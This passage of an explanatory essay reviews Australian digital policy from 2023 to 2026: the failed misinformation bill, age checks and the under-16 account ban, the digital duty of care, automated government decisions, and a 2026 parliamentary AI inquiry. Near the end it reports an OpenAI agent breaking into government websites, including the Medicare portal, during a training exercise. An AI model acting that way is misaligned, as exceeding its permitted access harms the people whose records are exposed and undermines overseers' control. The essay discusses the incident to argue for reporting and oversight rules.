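O'Shea and colleagues wanted a firmer limit on ACMA. The draft required ACMA to consider whether a code burdened political communication and whether the burden was reasonable. They would have required it to be satisfied that every code complied with Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which allows restrictions on expression only when necessary for a purpose such as public health or the rights of others. They also wanted regular parliamentary review, information powers limited to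 de-identified data, and a clear rule that codes address systems rather than individual posts.

O'Shea and colleagues mainly objected that the bill treated a symptom of the platforms' business model. Platforms earn money by holding attention, and divisive content holds it well, so they put privacy reform first, to make that business less profitable. They also feared that industry-written codes would become a form of self-regulation, because the companies, unlike charities, can afford to take part in every round of drafting.

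### Satire and professional news

The fourth recommendation was to treat satire and parody as content that can do harm. Bruns and colleagues cited a cartoon series on right-wing senator Pauline Hanson's official YouTube channel. One episode, since deleted, showed Penny Wong, an Asian-Australian senator, serving the prime minister soup with a bat in it, an allusion to a debunked theory of how COVID-19 began. They noted that such theories had accompanied racist attacks on Asian-Australians during the pandemic. They proposed that "good faith" should not protect baseless claims that perpetuate racist tropes or damage the credibility of elections, and argued that good faith is almost impossible to assess online.

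The example shows how hard this would be to apply. A senator's cartoon about her opponents is political speech, however ugly. Even without the exemption, it would have counted as misinformation only if it was likely to contribute to serious harm, and one cartoon probably isn't. But platforms would have had to make that judgement about every dubious joke, and many would have found it safer to remove them. DMRC was right that a good-faith test doesn't work, but its suggested replacement would have required platforms to decide which jokes are racist, which is no easier.

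DMRC had a stronger case for its fifth recommendation, which concerned news. The draft's definition of a news source included websites and internet video programs. An outlet could qualify for the exemption under its own internal standards if those standards were comparable to a recognised journalistic code and the outlet was editorially independent of the people it covered. A partisan YouTube program could therefore have written its own standards and claimed the exemption. Bruns and colleagues blamed such programs for some of the worst falsehoods of the pandemic and asked the government to re-examine the definition. O'Shea and colleagues asked the government to consider dropping the exemption.

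Under the exemption, for example, ACMA could have asked platforms how they were handling users' posts about the 5G rumour, but the law would not have covered the professional news stories that spread it to a wider public. However, removing the exemption would have given platforms a legal reason to suppress journalism, and most established outlets are already subject to a press or broadcasting code.

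DMRC described how the European Union had dealt with the same conflict in its Digital Services Act. News organisations lobbied unsuccessfully for a rule against platforms interfering with editorial content, partly because people disagreed about who counts as media. The Act instead requires the largest platforms to respect fundamental rights, including media freedom, when they tackle disinformation. Bruns and colleagues observed that the Australian draft had no such safeguard against platforms restricting too much.

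This was perhaps the most important criticism in the submission, but DMRC made it in passing while discussing news and did not turn it into a recommendation. That is odd, because its proposals on intent, satire and news could all have brought more speech under the law.

### Access to platform data

The sixth recommendation was to make platforms share data with outside researchers, with safeguards for private messages. Twitter had long offered academics an application programming interface (API), which let software request posts in bulk. X closed the academic version and replaced the rest with subscriptions that DMRC called prohibitively expensive. Bruns and colleagues said this had "significantly hampered" their ability to track misinformation on the platform.

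They didn't think voluntary alternatives were good enough. Platforms choose what their transparency dashboards include, restrict how researchers use the data and can withdraw access without notice. Facebook once gave researchers a dataset with serious errors. Data donation, which ADM+S's Australian Ad Observatory uses to study advertising, doesn't require platforms' permission but shows only what volunteers see.

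DMRC's own researchers would have benefited from this recommendation, but the argument for it doesn't depend on trusting DMRC. A regulator that sees only the platforms' own figures can't easily check them, and the bill would have let ACMA decide how much of what it collected to publish. O'Shea and colleagues wanted publication to be compulsory. More access would also help to answer the free-speech objection, because researchers could look for posts that platforms had wrongly removed as well as misinformation they had missed.

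X soon provided another example of the limits of voluntary arrangements. During the referendum it closed the channels users had for reporting misinformation, and it refused to cooperate when DIGI's complaints committee investigated. In November 2023 the committee removed X from the code, the strongest penalty available.

### What changed in the 2024 bill

The department received more than 24,000 responses to the draft, and the government introduced a revised bill in September 2024. Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 1* (2024), the introduction to a Senate committee's report on the bill, lists the main changes. HSF Kramer's *Combatting misinformation and disinformation in Australia* (2024) describes the new test for satire. Set against DMRC's requests, the result was mixed:

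| DMRC's request in 2023 | The bill in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Widen the definition of the problem | Still confined to platforms, but no longer exempted government-authorised content or authorised electoral matter |
| Or rename it as a transparency and accountability bill | Kept its name, but required platforms to publish risk assessments, misinformation policies and media literacy plans |
| Drop the distinction based on intent | Kept it, and extended disinformation to false content spread through inauthentic behaviour such as bots |
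| Narrow the satire exemption | Replaced good faith with whether content "would reasonably be regarded as parody or satire" |
| Re-examine the news exemption | Kept it, and the House of Representatives extended it to news under the community radio codes |
| Give researchers access to data | House amendments let ACMA set up access schemes and made platforms publish their policies on access |

The satire test changed from what the maker intended to whether people would recognise the content as satire. A plainly satirical racist cartoon would have stayed exempt whatever its maker intended, and a sincere joke that nobody recognised as one could have lost its protection. Platforms can at least apply this test by looking at the post. On news, the bill moved away from DMRC's position.

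Researchers gained the most, but only when the House amended the bill on 7 November 2024. The amendment would have allowed ACMA to create access schemes but not required it to. Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 4* lists Reset Tech Australia and the Human Rights Law Centre among the groups that had called for better access, so DMRC can't claim sole credit for the amendment.

The government also tightened the definitions by requiring content to be "reasonably verifiable" as false and by narrowing the list of harms. The bill ruled out any requirement to remove content or block users, except for disinformation spread through inauthentic behaviour. Before approving a code, ACMA had to be satisfied that it went no further than reasonably necessary to protect the community.

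None of this fully fixed the omission that DMRC had noticed. The Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank that opposed the bill, pointed out that platforms could be penalised for leaving misinformation up but not for removing legitimate speech. Parliament's Scrutiny of Bills Committee asked the communications minister, Michelle Rowland, whether ACMA should have to be satisfied that each code balanced protection from serious harm with freedom of expression. Rowland replied that ACMA would have to consider human rights anyway, and that naming a single right in the law could invite legal challenges. This did not persuade the committee, which warned that platforms had incentives to remove content but none to respect free expression, and recommended that the government consider adding the requirement. It would have been a fairly modest safeguard, and the EU already had a comparable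 one.

### Why the bill failed

The Senate referred the bill to its Environment and Communications Legislation Committee on 19 September 2024 and gave the public until the end of the month to respond. The committee published 105 submissions and also received more than 8,000 contributions from individuals and another 22,000 through campaigns.

Its report made a single recommendation, that the government withdraw the bill. Parliament of Australia's *Chair's Foreword* explains that the bill had no pathway through the Senate despite wide agreement on the problem, and blames members who put political positioning ahead of compromise. The Liberal-National Coalition, which had promised similar powers for ACMA in 2022, now opposed the bill. The Greens had also come out against it on 22 November, and Australian Greens' *Greens call for Government to withdraw mis & disinformation Bill* (2024) noted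 that it could not pass without them. The government dropped the bill.

The bill's opponents wanted very different things. *Senator Sharma's Additional Comments*, written for the Coalition, argued that the bill would suppress debate and that nobody should introduce one like it again. *Dissenting Report from Senator David Pocock*, an independent, preferred data access for accredited researchers and action against bots. *Australian Greens' Dissenting Report*, by Senator Hanson-Young, called for European-style rules on algorithms and transparency, and for a digital duty of care, which would legally require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users.

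Pocock's alternative was close to DMRC's second and sixth recommendations. A bill limited to transparency, research access and fake accounts would have avoided most of the dispute over who decides what is true, and might have won some crossbench votes. It would probably still have needed votes from the Greens, who wanted more.

### The climate information inquiry

The Senate returned to misinformation with an inquiry into the integrity of information on climate change and energy, the field of DMRC's bushfire research. Pearls and Irritations' *Climate misinformation inquiry stops short on reform* (2026) calls the committee's main report cautious. The article also sets out proposals for independent monitoring of online influence and for stronger powers to make platforms disclose information, label AI-generated content and pay penalties for amplifying false information.

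Penalties for amplification would bring back the problem with the 2024 bill, because platforms would again have a reason to suppress doubtful claims but no reason to leave true ones alone. Disclosure and independent monitoring would avoid that problem, and they come closest to what DMRC asked for in 2023. Three conservative senators wrote dissenting reports that rejected the Senate inquiry's main recommendations and questioned whether it should have taken place. One of them, Matt Canavan of the Nationals, called the inquiry "an attempt to bully and cajole people into silence".

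## Social media age limits, online safety and the 2026 AI inquiry

In May 2024, four months before the misinformation bill reached parliament, a joint committee began an inquiry into social media. It covered age limits, payments for news, falsehoods, algorithms and harmful content. According to *Australian social media inquiry* (Nickels, 2024), Michelle Rowland wanted parliament to understand how companies "dial up and down" healthy and anti-social content. DMRC and ADM+S made separate submissions, but Angus, Bruns, Burgess, Graham and Zahra Stardust signed both.

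DMRC attacked the premise of the inquiry. Angus, the centre's director, accused some media outlets of whipping up a "moral panic" among parents and warned that a quick fix before the 2025 election would hurt young and marginalised people (QUT, 2024). He and his 20 co-authors wanted to protect children within the digital environment rather than from it, for example by funding free, high-quality services that young people help to design. They also asked for more oversight of targeted advertising, European-style data access for researchers, and taxes on very large platforms to support journalism in place of the bargaining code.

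Angus may have been right about the media's motives, but that doesn't settle whether platforms harm children. A publicly funded alternative would take years to build and have to compete with TikTok for attention. It would also do little for a 13-year-old who is already on Instagram. Rules on advertising would help sooner, because they would change the services children use.

ADM+S asked a narrower question, which was whether age checks work.

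### The evidence on age estimation

A platform can check a user's age from an identity document or use software to estimate it, usually from an image of the face. Meese and colleagues argued that age estimation was unreliable. Their main evidence was a study by Stardust, Angus and two others, who ran a well-regarded neural network on 10,139 facial images. The network was most accurate for faces in the dataset's "Caucasian" category and least accurate for those in the "African" category. It misclassified boys more often than girls, especially up to the age of 12. It generally underestimated the ages of people 26 and over, sometimes by as much as 40 years.

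An error of 40 years could lock a 50-year-old out of Facebook. But for a limit at 16, errors at ages 14 to 17 matter most, and Meese and colleagues give no error rate for those ages. A tool that is usually within two years of the true age can easily pass a 30-year-old, but it can't tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. A platform could require an estimated age of 18 to keep out most 15-year-olds, but many 16- and 17-year-olds would then fail and have to prove their age another way.

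One model's results in 2024 show that a buyer should test each product by race, sex and age, but they don't predict how a newer product will perform, particularly one trained on more varied faces. The government's age assurance trial, which published its final report in September 2025, covered dozens of products and concluded that age checks could work in Australia, though no single method suited every case. Better tools had weakened the general claim that age estimation doesn't work, but facial estimates were still unreliable within about two or three years of the age limit.

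Meese and colleagues also cited a study of a large Australian gambling chain that used cameras to spot underage customers. The developers admitted in interviews that the tool had limited success. They had set it to err on the side of caution, so staff had to check its alerts in person, and the researchers called the system largely "performative". A platform with millions of users can't check people in person, so it would need a second automated check or a large appeals team.

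Their last example was China, which in 2019 limited under-18s to 90 minutes of video games on weekdays and three hours on weekends and holidays. Companies used facial recognition to enforce the limits. In 2021 the government cut the allowance to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and holidays. Meese and colleagues cited research that found no widespread fall in play after the 2019 rules, and treated the tougher rules as further evidence that the technology had failed.

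The Chinese case is weaker evidence than the image test. The research covered one segment of the games industry. Facial recognition matches a face to a known person, which is a different task from estimating an age, and a child can defeat it by borrowing a parent's account. The case is a good reason to expect evasion, but it doesn't show how accurate age estimation is.

### The Australian Ad Observatory

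Both centres wanted more scrutiny of targeted advertising, and ADM+S had built a tool for it. Outsiders can't easily study these ads because a platform shows them briefly and only to the people it selects. Meta's public ad library lists ads but doesn't reveal how often a particular person sees them.

The Australian Ad Observatory relies on data donation. Adult volunteers answer a short survey, including questions on age and gender, and install a browser plugin. As they browse Facebook, the plugin copies each ad's text, images and video for the researchers and records when the ad appeared. Between October 2021 and June 2024, about 1,900 people donated 737,000 sightings of 328,000 different ads.

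Researchers found over a hundred scam ads that used doctored photographs of celebrities to promote get-rich-quick schemes. They also found ads for BitStarz, an online casino registered in Curaçao that can't legally operate or advertise in Australia. Unhealthy food ads often used themes that appeal to children, and men aged 18 to 24 saw more of them than any other group. Alcohol ads appeared repeatedly in the evenings and on weekends. In provisional work on gambling, researchers found "bursts" of gambling ads, often when a person first logged in, and suggested that these might make up as much as 70% of the ads at the start of a session.

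The volunteers were not a random sample of Australians. People willing to install research software may differ from other users, and a browser plugin can't record ads in a phone app. The findings are therefore most reliable when one case is enough evidence. For example, a single BitStarz ad in an Australian's feed shows that Facebook's controls failed. The sample can't establish what share of all Facebook ads are scams. It also included no one under 18, so it can't show how many junk food ads children see. Some of the child-friendly ads were probably aimed at parents.

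Meese and colleagues separately cited a count of almost 40,000 different alcohol ads that companies published on Meta's platforms in a year. The Observatory, by contrast, records the ads that reached its volunteers. Neither figure measures how many alcohol ads a typical Australian sees.

In the BitStarz case, Australian law made it hard to hold either the casino or Meta responsible, so Meese and colleagues proposed that ACMA be able to order platforms to remove unlawful ads, as European regulators can. This power would be easier to defend than the misinformation bill, because a regulator can establish that a casino has no licence without ruling on a political claim.

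### The under-16 account ban

The committee reported on 18 November 2024. It recommended a duty of care for platforms and compulsory data access for researchers, but not an age ban. Parliament still passed one later that month, after giving the public about a day to comment on the bill. Since 10 December 2025, major platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms face penalties of up to A$49.5 million, but children and their parents face none.

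Supporters argued that parents couldn't solve the problem one family at a time. A child who stays off Snapchat while the rest of the class uses it misses out on much of their social life, but would miss little if nobody in the class had an account. Albanese also compared the ban to the drinking age, which sets a standard even though some teenagers get around it. These are good arguments, and inaccurate age checks don't refute them, but the first depends on most classmates leaving the platform.

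Angus and the law professor Christine Parker describe a study of more than 400 teenagers in an article reproduced in ADM+S's *Automation and the future of human and planetary health* (2026). The researchers found little evidence of a substantial immediate fall in use. Three months into the ban, more than 85% of the participants under 16 were still using platforms it covered, most of them through their own accounts. Of those who tried to use a restricted service, 15% to 19% reported using a fake account and 6% to 11% a private browser.

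The eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, reported in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Both findings can be true, since children may have several accounts, abandon old ones and open new ones. The study covered a short period, relied on teenagers' own reports, and measured use rather than wellbeing. The ban might work better for younger children who have never had an account, but supporters can't yet point to a large change in behaviour.

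Inaccurate software explains only part of this. About a third of the under-16s still on restricted platforms had not faced a sophisticated age check, so the companies had barely tried to stop them. In September 2026 the government proposed to let the eSafety Commissioner demand documents from platforms and obtain evidence from other firms, such as app stores and the suppliers of age checks. That would help to establish whether age checks fail because the software doesn't work or because platforms don't use it properly.

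The ban also has a drawback that could be predicted from DMRC's argument. Angus, Burgess and Amanda Third point out that YouTube limits how often it shows teenagers' accounts certain videos that may be harmful in large quantities, such as makeup tutorials. Australian under-16s can still watch YouTube without logging in, but they no longer get these protections. How much they lose is uncertain, because outsiders have few ways to test whether the protections work.

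### The digital duty of care

The government next turned to a digital duty of care, which the Greens had called for in 2024. On 8 September 2026 the government published a draft and allowed two weeks for comment. In a submission that ADM+S summarised, Parker, Angus and eight colleagues welcomed the change from what they called "piecemeal rules". They wanted the duty to be flexible enough to cover new technologies. Most of their detailed recommendations were about data. They said platforms should maintain searchable libraries of ads and other content, and users should be able to download what a platform has shown them and donate it to research. They also wanted researchers abroad to be able to join projects led from Australia.

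A right to download would help fill a gap in the Ad Observatory because it could cover what people see on their phones. ADM+S also has an interest here. It backed a call for continued funding of the Australian Internet Observatory, a national research facility that began as an ADM+S initiative, though researchers at other Australian universities can use it too.

The draft also allowed approved university researchers to use "sock puppets", fictitious accounts created to test a platform. In Angus and Graham's example, researchers create identical accounts, let half of them watch conspiracy videos, and compare what the platform recommends to each half. Since the accounts differ in only one way, the test can show what the videos caused, which donated data usually can't. But artificial accounts don't behave quite like people, so researchers need both methods. The draft would protect researchers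 from being sued under Australian law, though it couldn't stop a case in the United States, where X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 and lost.

Communications Minister Anika Wells introduced the bill on 15 October. It would require platforms to protect everyone from seriously harmful material and conduct, and to protect children from harmful design features. Penalties could exceed A$100 million. ADM+S had wanted flexibility, but the bill, unlike the draft, did not let the minister add new categories of serious harm without an Act of Parliament. There is a good reason for this limit, since a minister who can extend the list alone can also extend it to awkward political speech.

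Another change addressed platforms removing too much content. Meta and YouTube had taken down a 2023 campaign explaining that HIV treatment prevents transmission, and social media companies removed warnings about dangerous drugs three days before a Canberra music festival. Public health researchers, including Kath Albury of ADM+S, warned that the draft would encourage more such removals. The bill now excludes public health material, professional news and academic research, and no longer lists encouraging drug use as a harm. Albury, Parker and Weatherall noted that health groups might still have no new way to appeal when a platform wrongly removes their material.

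The government promoted the bill by promising that people could switch off "the algorithm". Angus, Burgess and Third objected that every feed needs rules for what to include and in what order, and that platforms need algorithms to find the harmful patterns the duty covers. A feed of followed accounts can also have problems. Fan Yang of ADM+S and two colleagues found that publishers on China's WeChat, where users see news only from accounts they follow, competed for subscribers with frequent, low-quality clickbait. Giving users more choice is still worthwhile, but they could have finer controls than an off switch, such as a feed that favours sources they choose.

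In an eSafety survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 78% had used an AI chatbot, and 54% of those had done so for personal or social reasons. Fraser and Raffaele Ciriello think the bill would work well against harmful content but might miss harm that builds up over many conversations, such as dependence on a companion bot. They want companies to manage all reasonably foreseeable risks and test how conversations develop over time.

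The bill was still before parliament at the end of October, and a Senate inquiry was due to report by the end of the year. The Coalition was unlikely to support it. The Greens backed it in principle but wanted higher penalties and a right for individuals to sue.

### Automated decisions in government

ADM+S also advised on the government's own use of technology. In October 2024, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Parliamentary Committee of Public Accounts and Audit Inquiry*, repeated the centre's view that the rules should cover automation in general. Their example illustrates this better than Robodebt does, because the technology changed while the task stayed the same. Australia had long used a statistical formula to estimate a jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment, which affected the funding for their support. They understood that its replacement used machine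 learning. A law limited to AI might cover the new tool and miss the old one, although either could misjudge the same person.

They also warned that agencies could remove people from decisions without anyone outside noticing. For example, an agency might use software to flag drivers who appear to be holding a phone, and have an officer review each photograph. As the software became more accurate, the agency could let it issue fines without that review. The agency might not need to buy or change anything, so parliament would not be alerted by a contract or tender. Weatherall and colleagues wanted clear records of such choices and a central body that could impose standards across government. They considered the federal government's existing standards for itself weaker than the voluntary standards it had drafted for business.

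The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit (2025) responded by calling for a working group on mandatory rules and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. The Joint Committee cited the ADM+S submission but, as ADM+S reported, also wanted official guidance to define all AI systems clearly. Clear definitions would make the guidance easier to follow, but they would keep the distinction between AI and non-AI systems that Weatherall and colleagues thought unimportant.

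The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework for automated decisions, as the Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended. In *Submission to the Attorney-General Department consultation paper on ADM reform*, Bello y Villarino, Terry Carney and colleagues argued that the department had concentrated on legislation and neglected enforcement. ADM+S's account of the submission, *Call for a more comprehensive regulatory framework for automated decision-making* (2025), lists checks before a system goes into use, active monitoring afterwards, an independent oversight body, and transparency requirements when agencies buy systems.

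Robodebt supports this emphasis, but an oversight body would need the power to stop a system quickly, because a critical report two years later does little to help someone who has received a debt notice.

Progress was slow. A Senate committee had also called for a legal framework in November 2024, as iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* reported, but the Australian Government (2026) did not table its response until 1 April 2026. According to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) page, the Attorney-General's Department had received more than 40 submissions but, as of August 2025, had promised only to use the feedback.

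### The 2026 AI inquiry

Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026. Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026), in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, said the government had backed an Opposition initiative. *From patchwork to playbook*, a briefing by the law firm Clayton Utz, describes a broad remit that includes the economy, national security and the adequacy of existing laws. Submissions closed on 14 September.

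Weatherall and 13 colleagues made a submission for ADM+S. According to ADM+S, they doubted some of the claims about AI and productivity. Their research with senior Victorian public servants suggested that agencies may overestimate the gains in the short and medium term, and that larger gains need preparation and investment. They wanted organisations to plan how to measure the benefits before adopting AI, and to involve workers, who may notice problems such as extra errors. The advice is sensible, but interviews with managers in one state can't show how AI will affect the national economy.

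They also recommended that Australia take a national approach to AI literacy and that planners treat digital access as an essential service in new developments, because one in five Australians experiences high levels of digital exclusion. On sovereignty, they thought Australia needed enough expertise and infrastructure to understand and control the systems it uses, and to change supplier when necessary, but didn't have to own every part of the technology.

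Their legal recommendations were more urgent. They wanted binding law to replace voluntary standards on automated decisions in government. They also wanted clearer rules for everyone on which company is responsible when several have contributed to a harmful system, and stronger duties to document, test, monitor and keep records of high-impact uses. They warned that "continued inaction" made "potentially irrecoverable harm" more likely. They said independent researchers should have data, legal protection and opportunities to test AI systems, since regulators can't find every problem themselves.

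Much of this was already in the 2023 submission, including shared responsibility and access for researchers. Sovereignty and productivity had since become more prominent, and the centre was more willing to support rules specifically for AI developers. In 2023, Weatherall and colleagues had warned against treating AI as a special legal category. In an October 2026 submission on data centres and AI training, Weatherall, Fraser and three colleagues asked for mandatory safety evaluations, incident reports and independent oversight of AI companies.

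The breach of the Medicare portal makes this change easier to defend. Robodebt's harm came from a government policy, and the software hardly mattered. The OpenAI agent broke into government websites during a training exercise, before any customer had used it. A law about automated decisions wouldn't cover that, because nobody had asked the agent to decide anything about a citizen.

Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney and Jeannie Paterson pointed out that an Australian business with a turnover of A$3 million must notify people after a serious data breach, but OpenAI had no legal duty to tell anyone that its agent had broken in. Hacking offences also assume that a human intended the act. In submissions to the inquiry, they proposed a duty on AI developers to take reasonable care, a right for injured people to sue, registration of large providers with a local contact, and compulsory reporting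 of breaches. The right to sue may be hard to use, because a victim would have to show what OpenAI should have foreseen, and most of the evidence would be in OpenAI's files. Compulsory reporting would also help victims prove their case.

OpenAI and Anthropic accepted part of this by supporting mandatory reporting. The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026) previewed their appearance before the committee on 6 October, alongside Google and Microsoft. A week later the committee sent the prime minister a letter with early recommendations, including independent safety checks for AI companies. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported accusations that the government had vetted the letter, and one senator's concern about interference.

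Albanese had also set up a taskforce to examine whether existing processes could handle AI cyber incidents. The safeguards he announced in November should make another breach less likely and harder to hide, but on their own they wouldn't compensate people whose records an agent had opened.

The committee published its final report in late November. In Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*, several technology executives called its recommendations a solid start, provided the government acts on them.
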